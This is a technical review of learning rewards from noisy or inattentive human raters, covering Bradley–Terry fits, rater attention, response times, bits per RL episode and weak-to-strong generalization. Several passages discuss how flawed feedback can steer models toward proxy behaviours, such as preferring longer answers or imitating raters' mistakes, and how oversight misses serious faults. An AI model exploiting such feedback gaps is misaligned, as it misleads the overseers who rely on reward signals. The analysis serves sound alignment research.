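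Work from 2026 finds similar limits for other goals. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how much reward a trained model loses through errors in its reward estimates. For a linear reward, the worst-case loss is at least of order d/n, even without noise added for privacy. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) seek a ranking that may misorder two items only if their rewards differ by less than some gap g. If the rater's impression of each item includes random noise of variance V, the number of rankings she must provide grows as V/g². A small gap combined with large noise gives a small edge, so this is the same inverse-square relationship in different units. If she names only her favourite each time, the number of responses needed also grows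 in inverse proportion to how often the least popular item wins.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzes numerical scores from a rater who may be generous on one prompt and harsh on another. Subtracting two scores for the same prompt removes that shift entirely. For a linear reward, the remaining error is mainly the variance of the random noise times the number of features, divided by the number of scores.

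An experiment by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, suggests that neural reward models also tolerate random errors. They prove, for a simplified model, that the reward gained by selecting outputs can grow at most like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their proof gives the same form for perfect labels and for labels that follow the noisy Bradley–Terry model. In the experiment, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. When noise changed 33.6% of the labels, the gain still followed the square root of log M, though less closely. They suspect that noisy labels need larger samples before the errors average out.

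Those labels were about 66% accurate, well above chance, and the errors fell mostly on pairs with similar rewards, where mistakes matter least. The curve also rises slowly as labels are added, even when they are perfect. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

### What the guarantee assumes

These results depend on three premises: errors are independent, the learner knows whether the labels are more or less accurate than chance, and their accuracy differs from chance on every question that matters.

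Asking again helps only if the new answer can differ from the old one. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which repeating a comparison always gives the same result, as might happen if a pair of answers misleads every rater in the same way. No method can then reliably recover the exact order, however many comparisons it makes. An approximate order is still possible because errors on different pairs are independent, so comparisons with other items reveal roughly where each item belongs. The best achievable guarantee is that every item lands within a distance proportional to log n of its true place, where n is the number of items.

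Near chance, even that may be hard to compute. Geissmann and colleagues' fast algorithm is guaranteed only for error rates below 25%. An older method covers every rate below 50%, but by their reading of its analysis, the bound on its running time at 55% accuracy is n raised to a power above one billion. Errors that many pairs share, such as those caused by a preference for length, do more damage because comparisons with other items repeat them.

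**A known direction.** A learner can reverse the labels of a rater who is usually wrong, if it knows that she is. Finding out whether she is right 55% or 45% of the time is the same statistical problem as settling one pair. It takes about 270 questions with known answers, or 136 on average if the developer stops as soon as the result is clear. The developer has to do this only once for a stable channel, but must repeat it for every new rater whose direction is in doubt. Majority voting requires only the direction, while methods that update a belief also require an estimate of the accuracy, which Wang and colleagues, for example, assume the learner already has.

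**Raters need an edge on every question.** An average accuracy of 55% can include very different edges on different questions. If raters have an edge of 0.09 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, the average edge is 0.05, but 95% reliability takes about 84 labels on each easy question and 6,800 on each hard one. That averages about 3,400 labels per question, nearly 13 times the 270 needed if the edge were 0.05 on every question. If the edge on a question is exactly zero, no number of labels will settle it. Similarly, Xing proves that unless there is a minimum level of attention on every question, no finite number of labels guarantees the right answer on all of them.

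The result is worse when the edge is negative on some questions. Suppose raters are 65% accurate on 75 questions and 25% accurate on the other 25, for an average of 55%. With enough labels, the majority will be right on all of the 75 and wrong on all of the 25, where a single label would have been right a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy still rises from 55% to 75%, but more labels can't raise it further. The size of the majorities doesn't reveal the mistakes, because raters agree more on the questions they get wrong (75%) than on those they get right (65%).

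*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows how much depends on this premise. Under one standard noise condition, any classifier that disagrees with the best one must make extra errors in proportion to how often they disagree. A learner can then reach any desired accuracy with enough labels. Under another condition, called adversarial noise, only the overall rate of label errors is limited, and the errors can fall wherever they do the most harm. In that setting, the methods compared in the paper tolerate a label error rate of at most a constant multiple of the final error rate they aim for, and an average label error rate of 45% is far above that limit.

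The requirement can be relaxed when the edge disappears because two answers are almost equally good. Raters will split almost evenly, but choosing the worse answer does little harm. For this reason, Alovisetti and colleagues tolerate mistakes between items with similar rewards, and Gretta and Price look for a position that is close enough instead of the exact one. The same tolerance would be harmful if raters split evenly because they had overlooked a serious fault in one of the answers.

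## The second view: a near-even split can hide a large difference

Suppose two programs do the same job, but one leaves a password where an attacker could find it. Raters who skim the code might split 50–50. They might also split 50–50 on two programs that differ only in variable names. The labels look the same, although the first pair differs a great deal in quality and the second hardly at all.

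Xing argues that raters are especially likely to miss the differences that matter most for safety, such as whether a fluent answer subtly misleads or whether a plan has risks that appear late. If so, labels carry the least information on the comparisons where a developer most needs them.

### Attention as a multiplier

Xing adds two quantities to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ

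Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find if she considered everything relevant and applied the developer's intended standard. Her attention, β, determines how strongly that difference affects her choice. The default, η, represents anything that sways her regardless of merit, such as an answer's position or format. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which β = 1 and η = 0 for every pair.

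The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people ration their attention because it takes effort. In this theory, a rater benefits from choosing well but loses κ units of utility for each unit of mutual information between the evidence and her choice. For any evidence, her best strategy produces log-odds of this form, with β equal to 1/κ, so halving κ doubles her attention. The theory doesn't fully determine how her choices average out over different evidence, so Xing treats the formula as an assumption that the theory motivates.

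Earlier work on reward learning also used a multiplier β, to measure how rational a person's choices are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the learner infers too much from noisy choices. In Xing's model, β can differ from one pair to the next, which causes further problems.

### Information falls with the square of attention

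A rater with an attention of 1 and no default picks the better of two answers 88% of the time when their rewards differ by 2. If her attention falls to 0.1, she picks it only 55% of the time, and the information in her label falls from 0.47 bits to 0.0072. Near chance and with no default, a label carries about

β² Var(Δ) / (8 ln 2)

bits about the reward difference, where Var(Δ) is the variance of the difference as the learner sees it beforehand.

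If the rewards of two answers differ by δ, it takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels to decide which answer is better. This is the inverse-square law for the edge, written in terms of β and δ, since the edge is about βδ/4 near chance. With a reward difference of 2 and full attention (β = 1), the majority of three labels is right 96% of the time. With an attention of 0.1 (β = 0.1) and the same reward difference, it takes about 270 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

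Even splits look much more informative under the standard model, Bradley–Terry. Fisher information measures how precisely one label lets us estimate a quantity. In this model, a label's Fisher information about the reward difference is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing A. It is highest, at ¼, when q is one half. If the difference rises from 0 to 1, the share choosing A rises from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect. If the difference rises from 4 to 5, the share rises only from 98% to 99%.

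When raters have limited attention β, the Fisher information per label becomes β²q(1 − q). At an even split, estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 labels if β is 1 and 1,600 if β is 0.1. A learner that assumes the standard model and looks for even splits may therefore collect many of its labels on pairs that its raters can't judge.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

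Uneven attention can also make the fitted rewards wrong, no matter how many labels there are. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Raters have no default, but they notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the difference between A and either of them. That might happen if B and C are drafts of the same text and A is written in another style. The table uses one version of this example.

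| Pair | Reward difference | Attention | Share choosing the better answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.2% |

The majority prefers the better answer in every pair. But if raters judge each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 0.33, A 0.27 and C 0, which ranks B first even though it is only the second-best answer.

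When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the fitted order is the order of total wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 105 in total and B wins about 110, because B wins 62 of its comparisons with C. Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes the learner more certain of the wrong order. Near chance, A comes first only if the developer requests more than twice as many comparisons between A and B as for each of the other pairs.

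Taking the majority vote on each pair would give the right order here, but a reward model can't store three separate results because it has to give each answer one score.

### A test for whether scores can fit

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds along any closed loop of comparisons add up to zero, since each answer's reward is added once and subtracted once. In the example, the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and −0.1 for C over A, which add up to 0.5. Xing proves that a single set of scores can reproduce all the log-odds if and only if they add up to zero around every loop.

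If a loop fails the test, part of the data is cyclic. Luo and Liu (2026) explain in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* how to split any set of comparison results into a part that score differences can explain and a cyclic remainder that no scores can. Near chance, a Bradley–Terry fit keeps the part that scores can explain and discards the remainder. In the three-answer example, the remainder accounts for 31% of the total squared log-odds, even though the majorities form no cycle.

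Passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure quality. The data would pass if raters gave all pairs equal attention, and the scores would then be right apart from their scale. But the data would also pass if each answer had a fixed bonus, such as from raters' liking for a familiar format. Suppose A is better than B by 1, attention is 0.2, and B gets a bonus of 0.5 for its format. The log-odds for A are then −0.3, and 57% of raters choose B. The test can't detect the bonus because the bonus affects choices exactly as a reward would.

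Getting a ranking also doesn't show that the objects have a real order, because, as Luo and Liu point out, the fit produces scores for any connected set of comparisons, even if the results are random. They construct sixteen results among five objects that mostly form cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The fit still ranks the objects, but its scores explain only 6% of the variation. Of all the ways to assign winners to the sixteen comparisons, 90% would give scores that explain at least as much.

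### Reward, attention and default cannot be separated

When 55% of raters choose A, the log-odds are 0.2. Very different situations can produce that number:

| Default (η) | Attention (β) | Reward difference (Δ) | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | A is slightly better, and raters judge carefully |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2 | A is much better, but raters rarely notice |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −5 | B is far better, but raters like A's format |

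More labels would measure the 0.2 more precisely without favouring any row. Xing proves more generally that, for any choice probabilities and any proposed rewards, some set of defaults makes the two fit perfectly. A larger reward model doesn't help, and a prior belief about rewards only selects one of the explanations that fit.

Ruling out defaults helps recover the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Any rewards that agree with the majority on each pair then fit the feedback, given suitable levels of attention. In the three-answer example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0. The sizes matter when a system must weigh a small, frequent benefit against a rare but serious fault.

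The standard model avoids this ambiguity by assuming one fixed β for all comparisons and a person who sees everything relevant. Under these assumptions, unlimited choices determine the total reward of every sequence of events up to a constant, according to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

Developers can design the task to remove some defaults. For example, showing the two answers in random order cancels a preference for the left-hand side, but not one for bullet points, which stay with the answer wherever it appears.

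### Testing the idea on Chatbot Arena votes

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard gives each chatbot a single score from a Bradley–Terry fit, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. Xing looked for cyclic patterns in 57,477 of these comparisons. After removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots.

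Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and used them to simulate 2,000 sets of votes of the same size. The cyclic share was 4.2% in the real votes and averaged 2.5% in the simulated ones. A share as high as the real one would be rare if single scores were enough to explain the votes (p = 0.008).

The misfit is real but small. Using single scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. The finding also depends somewhat on how the analysis treats ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the evidence weakens to p = 0.06.

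Xing cautions that the result doesn't establish limited attention as the cause. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can create cycles even if each person's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model. The results by type of prompt are also inconclusive. The excess was largest for coding, where judging takes effort, but even that excess could be due to chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, although checking an answer there presumably takes effort too.

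A larger study of Arena votes points to a different source of variation. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that votes between similar models were further from even than the models' scores implied. The researchers reasoned that if limited attention were the main influence, votes between models that are hard to tell apart should be closer to even. Relative to unrelated models, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. For different sizes of one model generation, the figure was 1.26. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

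The likely explanation is that similar answers leave only a few details to compare, so a difference in quality stands out. Models with more similar wording did get more decisive votes. However, voters who notice no difference can call a tie, and the main analysis excludes ties. Two versions of one model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting ties as half wins lowers the multiplier from 1.37 to 1.19, still above 1.

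So the multiplier seems to vary between pairs, as Xing assumes, but similarity appears to sharpen judgments, not blur them. This has only a slight effect on the leaderboard, partly because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for it, no two related models swapped places. They caution that reward models may behave differently, because these models score individual answers to a given prompt, not a model's overall performance.

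Neither study can show how often voters miss a serious fault, because the votes come with no independent measure of which answer was better.

### What response times add

One reply to Xing's argument is to measure more than the choice. The paper's appendix applies this approach to data from an earlier experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference is known and each participant's attention can be calculated, with results from 0.45 to 2.70. Near chance, a sixfold range in attention means a 36-fold range in information per label.

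Each choice carried 0.33 bits about the difference between the bars, including its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of that difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little but far more than the choice carried. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version:

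1. The rater starts with no leaning towards either answer.
2. Evidence accumulates over time. It drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the reward difference μ, with random noise added.
3. She chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, or B when it reaches −a. A cautious rater has a high barrier.

The model gives the chance of choosing A and the average decision time as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aμ)) and E[T] = a tanh(aμ) / μ

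Ignoring response times reduces this to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the choices determine only the product aμ. Dividing the average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1) by the average time gives μ/a. Together, aμ and μ/a determine both the reward difference and the rater's caution.

For example, a careful rater with a barrier of 1 who faces a difference of 0.1 picks the better answer 55% of the time, and so does a hasty rater with a barrier of 0.1 who faces a difference of 1. The hasty rater decides about 100 times as fast. So when choices split almost evenly, fast decisions suggest carelessness, while slow ones suggest that the answers are close.

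Other work supports the general idea. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that noisy choices can't reveal preferences without assumptions about the noise, but that response times can if their distributions meet a simple condition. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a similar result for a learner that must adapt to new people.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the method to anonymous raters with different tastes. Their estimator recovers the average preference even if each person makes only one choice, as long as everyone is equally cautious. They tested it on choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between their estimate and the average preference was about 0.998, where 1 means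 the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, so adding response times gave a consistent but small gain.

Response times may help less when choices are near chance. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that they help most when preferences are strong, because nearly everyone then makes the same choice and only the speed shows how strong the preference is. Response times add little when preferences are weak, though they may still help identify hasty raters.

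A more serious limitation is that response times can't reveal a fault the rater can't see. Suppose a careful rater with no knowledge of security compares the two programs from the start of this section. She sees nothing wrong with the one that exposes the password, so she decides slowly and picks either program about half the time. The drift-diffusion model would show a near-tie, as it would if the programs were equally good.

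Results on real language data are mixed. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. Response times were not a useful signal of how strong a preference was, possibly because the raters also had to answer other questions about each pair. Agreement among the four raters worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. However, agreement, like response time, fails when all the raters overlook a fault. They will tend to split evenly, and the method will treat the split as a weak preference.

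Most developers can't use response times yet because, as Echenique and colleagues note, standard preference data sets for language models don't include them. Recording them would take very little effort.

### Raising attention

A developer can also try to make the difference easier to notice. Near chance, tripling a rater's attention provides as much information as collecting nine times as many labels. So if running both programs tripled a rater's attention but made each label take five times as long, she would still provide more information per hour.

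Xing sees this as one role for scalable oversight, a field that develops ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to judge. For instance, an AI assistant could point out possible faults before the rater decides. By the same reasoning, choosing questions more cleverly can't replace such help if it leaves the rater's attention unchanged.

This kind of help could backfire. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) examines how people change their own effort when they receive AI advice before deciding how much to investigate, and when that change improves or worsens the outcome. If a rater simply follows the assistant, the advice becomes part of her default and she pays no more attention to the answers. Any mistake in the advice will then affect every rater who relies on it.

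Developers can test whether an aid works on pairs whose difference they already know. For example, they could put an exposed password into one of two programs and count how often raters reject that program, with and without the aid. The programs should be written in different styles, because if they were otherwise identical, the password would probably stand out more than in ordinary work, and the test would overestimate the raters' attention.

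## The third view: a learner that already knows most needs few bits

More labels and more attentive raters both give the learner more information, but a learner that already knows most of the task needs less. If a language model can already write careful, sloppy and flattering answers, the feedback only has to indicate which kind the developer wants.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a model could adopt any of 1,000 behaviours, all equally likely beforehand, and only one is right. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Raters who are 55% accurate must provide at least 138 labels per bit, so they would need to provide at least about 1,400 labels.

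A simple method comes fairly close to this minimum. The developer counts how many labels agree with each behaviour and picks the behaviour with the most agreement. If every wrong behaviour disagrees with the right one on half of the pairs, about 3,000 labels are enough to identify the right behaviour with 95% reliability. Each label can concern a different pair, so the developer doesn't need to collect the roughly 270 labels it would take to settle any single pair.

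The number of labels needed rises steeply when two behaviours rarely differ. If they imply different choices on only one pair in a hundred, 99 labels in 100 don't help tell them apart, and a random sample needs about 27,000 labels instead of 270. This problem arises with a model that behaves well except in rare circumstances.

Selecting a behaviour that has prior probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits, so less likely behaviours need more labels. If the model can't produce the behaviour at all, no number of labels will select it, and the feedback would have to specify it from scratch. Specifying a one-megabyte program this way would take 8 million bits, or more than a billion labels at 55% accuracy.

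### How little a trained model needs

Real adaptations of language models fall between these extremes. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that brings a model to a given score on a task. The program can use the model's parameters without counting them toward its length, so the length measures only the information that the model lacks.

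On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the three models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. The trained version of a smaller OLMo3 model reached 67.6%, but with random parameters in that model, none of the programs tried raised the score above 1.1%.

With labels that are 55% accurate, 4,358 bits would take at least 600,000 labels. Gaining the last few points, to reach 78.4% with the largest model, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, or at least 166 million labels. A shorter program may exist in each case. But the lengths also leave out the work of finding the program, which can be hard with weak feedback even when the program is short. The researchers used correct training examples to find theirs.

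In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with an automatic check to adjust only 13 numbers, 208 bits in all, in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. The model's GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on example solutions raised it only to 83%.

The training used about 90,000 verdicts. Even if the checker had been only 55% accurate, those verdicts could have carried about 475 bits at the model's initial success rate, more than twice the size of the change. That calculation assumes an ideal learner, and no current training algorithm is ideal.

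In another set of tests in the paper, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers, so much of the larger gain may have come from things like answer format. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers, and Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Some models improve under random rewards, so a gain doesn't by itself show what the feedback contributed.

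Small changes also leave less room for overfitting. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the gap between a model's reward on its training questions and its reward on new ones in terms of the model's compressed size in bits.

### The dispute over one bit per episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In RLVR, it may run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and typically ends in one pass-or-fail result. Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a single pass or fail is very little information to learn from.

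Ord compares it with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict each next token of existing text. Each token provides at most about 16 bits, and perhaps 3 once the model predicts well. An episode of 10,000 tokens with one verdict at the end provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and an episode of a million tokens provides less than one millionth of a bit per token.

Even one bit per episode is a maximum. If the model passes with probability p, a perfect check provides H(p) bits on average, which reaches 1 only at a pass rate of 50%. A model that guesses one token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes once in 100,000 attempts on average, so each verdict provides about 0.0002 bits. Showing it the right token would provide 16.6 bits. Verdicts therefore provide very little information to a model that is still guessing at random, and errors by the checker reduce it further.

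On this view, some bits are much more useful than others. Much of the information from pre-training concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment (Ord's own example), while a verdict concerns the task the developer cares about. Morris and colleagues explain that the verdicts on k attempts at a question provide at most k bits. Over many attempts, however, training repeatedly reinforces whatever goes with passing, and the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel. An example solution contains more information, but nothing in it marks which parts matter, so the model has to absorb the irrelevant parts as well.

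Ord shows that a thousand pass-or-fail verdicts can provide at most 1,000 bits, whatever the algorithm, so a model couldn't learn a whole language from them. This doesn't mean that a particular task needs more than 1,000 bits, and Ord acknowledges that the value of information depends on what it is about. Scoring partial success would raise the limit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each score.

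The reply explains why a model that is already close to the right behaviour can improve quickly. It doesn't raise the limit on how much information feedback can deliver, and it assumes that the check is accurate and measures what the developer wants. Verdicts from a checker that is right only 55% of the time are about the right task but are almost entirely noise.

Ord expects the shortage of bits to make models narrower, with large gains on the tasks used in training and fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. The counting argument supports this to the extent that each skill needs its own bits. Skills that depend on the same choice, such as whether to check one's work, could improve together.

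### A student that surpasses its teacher

If feedback only has to select among existing abilities, a model might learn to do a task better than its supervisor can. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with small models standing in for people and larger models for the more capable systems that people may one day supervise. Their experiments had four steps:

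1. They trained a small model on correct labels, which made it the supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples and made mistakes on some of them.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

They then measured how far the student had closed the gap between the supervisor and the copy from step 4. If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the copy 90% and the student 75%, the student has closed half of the gap.

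On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which is much smaller. On reward modelling, where the student predicts which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The task closest to reward learning therefore gave the worst results, though the models are old now.

More labels were not always better. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and so perform no better than it. In reward modelling, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data.

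Later work supports the idea that prior knowledge determines whether a model can surpass a weak supervisor. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability emerged fairly abruptly as pre-training continued.

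Their mathematical model suggests why. A student with random parameters starts with almost no overlap with the target, and if the target is hard enough, the student fails even with correct labels unless the number of labels grows faster than the number of dimensions. Pre-training can bring the student close enough to the target to learn from flawed labels. It then improves until it reaches a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

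Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student that learns the easy, task-specific part of a target from its teacher and retains a harder part from its own pre-training. But they also describe how a student can surpass its teacher without knowing more. If the teacher has fitted the noise in its training data, a student with a stronger penalty on large parameters can smooth out the resulting errors. Surpassing the teacher therefore doesn't prove that a student drew on prior knowledge.

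### Labels that approach random guesses

Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) proves that a student can succeed even when its teacher's accuracy approaches 50%. In their model, each example is a long list of numbers, and the correct label depends on whether one hidden feature is positive or negative. In both the teacher's and the student's version of the list, a small group of features, including the hidden one, varies more than the rest. The hidden feature stands out much more in the student's version, which represents the student's better pre-training.

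The teacher learns from n correct labels and then labels a larger number of new examples, m, for the student. Wu and Sahai write all the quantities as powers of n. In the student's version there are n^p features, of which n^r are prominent, and the prominent ones account for a share n^(−q) of the total variance. With q_w and r_w as the teacher's values of q and r, the threshold for m is n^u, where

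u = q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if m is above the threshold and 50% if it is below, provided m stays under certain upper limits.

For example, let p = 3, q = 1 and r = 0.5 for the student, and 2, 1.5 and 0.25 for the teacher. With n = 10,000, the hidden feature has about a million times the variance of an ordinary one for the student, but only ten times for the teacher. The teacher's edge is on the order of 0.003, and the student needs more than n^1.25, or 100,000, weak labels. These figures are only a rough guide to scale, because the theorem applies to very large n and leaves out constant factors.

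Two quantities separate success from failure. One is how much of the true signal survives in the student's score for a new example, S, and the other is how much noise contaminates it, C. The student's accuracy is

½ + (1/π) arctan(S/C)

This gives 53% accuracy when S/C is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. In the model, S/C behaves like a power of n, so as n grows, accuracy approaches 100% if the exponent is positive and falls to chance if it is negative. Adding weak labels raises the exponent, which crosses zero at the threshold. In simulations with n = 50, accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping.

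The signal survives because the teacher's labels correlate very slightly with the hidden feature, and the student's representation amplifies that correlation. The teacher's errors are systematic, and the student has all the information it needs to reproduce them, but they are spread over a great many features, none of which stands out to the student. Enough labels can therefore overcome some systematic errors as well as random ones if the student's prior knowledge makes the truth more prominent than the mistakes, but a student with the same features as its teacher gains nothing.

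Wu and Sahai expect a third outcome when the teacher's errors point towards something moderately prominent to the student. With enough weak labels, the student would then learn to imitate its teacher.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value

Suppose a model that reads only text can learn from one of two supervisors. The first has an average squared error of 10, of which 9 comes from the colours on the page influencing its ratings and 1 comes from length. The second has an average squared error of 4, all from length. The model can't see colours, so with enough examples it inherits only the error from length, which is 1 for the first supervisor and 4 for the second. It should therefore learn from the first supervisor, even though the second is more accurate.

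Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that are linear in their labels, such as a model in which training changes only the final layer. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. In the paper's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. How often real supervisors have structured errors is an open question.

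Unlabelled examples aren't enough to determine which supervisor to use. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the examples and all the supervisors' ratings are identical but the truth differs. In the first, a student trained on one supervisor's ratings does worse than that supervisor, and in the second it does better. Any method that uses only the ratings must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of these situations.

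A few correct labels can help a great deal in choosing how to weight the supervisors. The expected loss is at most proportional to the number of supervisors minus one, divided by the number of correct labels. This bound doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation, so a developer could use far fewer correct labels to choose among five supervisors than to train the student directly.

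### When the model also knows the mistake

The counting argument assumes that the labels favour the right behaviour over all the others the model knows, which may be false. A model that can recognize a better answer can also recognize a longer one. Labels from Ben, the rater who always picks the longer answer, agree with "prefer the better answer" 55% of the time and with "prefer the longer answer" every time. Each label carries almost no information about quality but nearly one bit of evidence for the length rule, so ten of them favour length by about a thousand to one.

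The problem remains in milder cases. Suppose raters' choices agree with quality 55% of the time and with length 60% of the time, and the learner assumes that only one of these explains the labels. If it initially considers quality a thousand times more likely, each label still shifts the odds towards length by about 0.022 bits on average. After about 460 labels, it considers the two equally likely, and further labels strengthen the wrong conclusion. A learner that allows for both influences can detect both, but it can't tell from the labels which one the developer wanted.

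Burns and colleagues found this pattern when they compared different kinds of errors at the same accuracy. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its mistakes, the student barely improved on the supervisor. They then added random flips to one such supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

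They also made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the supervisor's answer to every prompt. The average share of the gap that students recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) supports this finding with a proof that a student picks up fewer misleading features from its teacher when the two represent those features less similarly.

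Human mistakes may be especially easy for language models to imitate, because the models learn from human writing. A capable model can predict what a rater would say, and that prediction fits raters' labels better than the truth does, so more knowledge could make the problem worse. Burns and colleagues did find that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But their students had not been trained to predict weaker models the way language models are trained to predict people, so the finding may not carry over to human raters.

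One remedy they tested was to reinforce the student's confident predictions even when the labels contradicted them. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the prompts contained the supervisor's answer, the average share recovered was only about 5%, with a wide margin of error. The method relies on the student's confident predictions being correct, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

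Correct labels can rule out the wrong behaviour directly. Ben's rule fails on 45% of pairs, so five correct labels on random pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one that contradicts it. If a wrong behaviour differs from the right one on only one pair in a hundred, reaching the same 95% chance takes about 300 correct labels, unless the developer already knows which pairs to label.

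## Do the errors of many weak raters cancel out?

The estimate of 270 labels to settle one pair at 55% accuracy assumes that all raters are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. Real crowds violate both assumptions. Unequal accuracy can help a developer, who can often identify the better raters without knowing the right answers. Shared errors are a much bigger problem because they limit how much information the labels can provide, no matter how many raters there are.

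### Two crowds of the same quality

Karger, Oh and Shah summarize a crowd with a single number in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2013). If a rater is right with probability p, then 2p − 1 is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The crowd's quality, q, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters. They prove that the number of labels needed per question grows in proportion to

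(1/q) × log(1/error)

where the error is the share of wrong final answers that the developer will accept. For the least favourable crowd of a given quality, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

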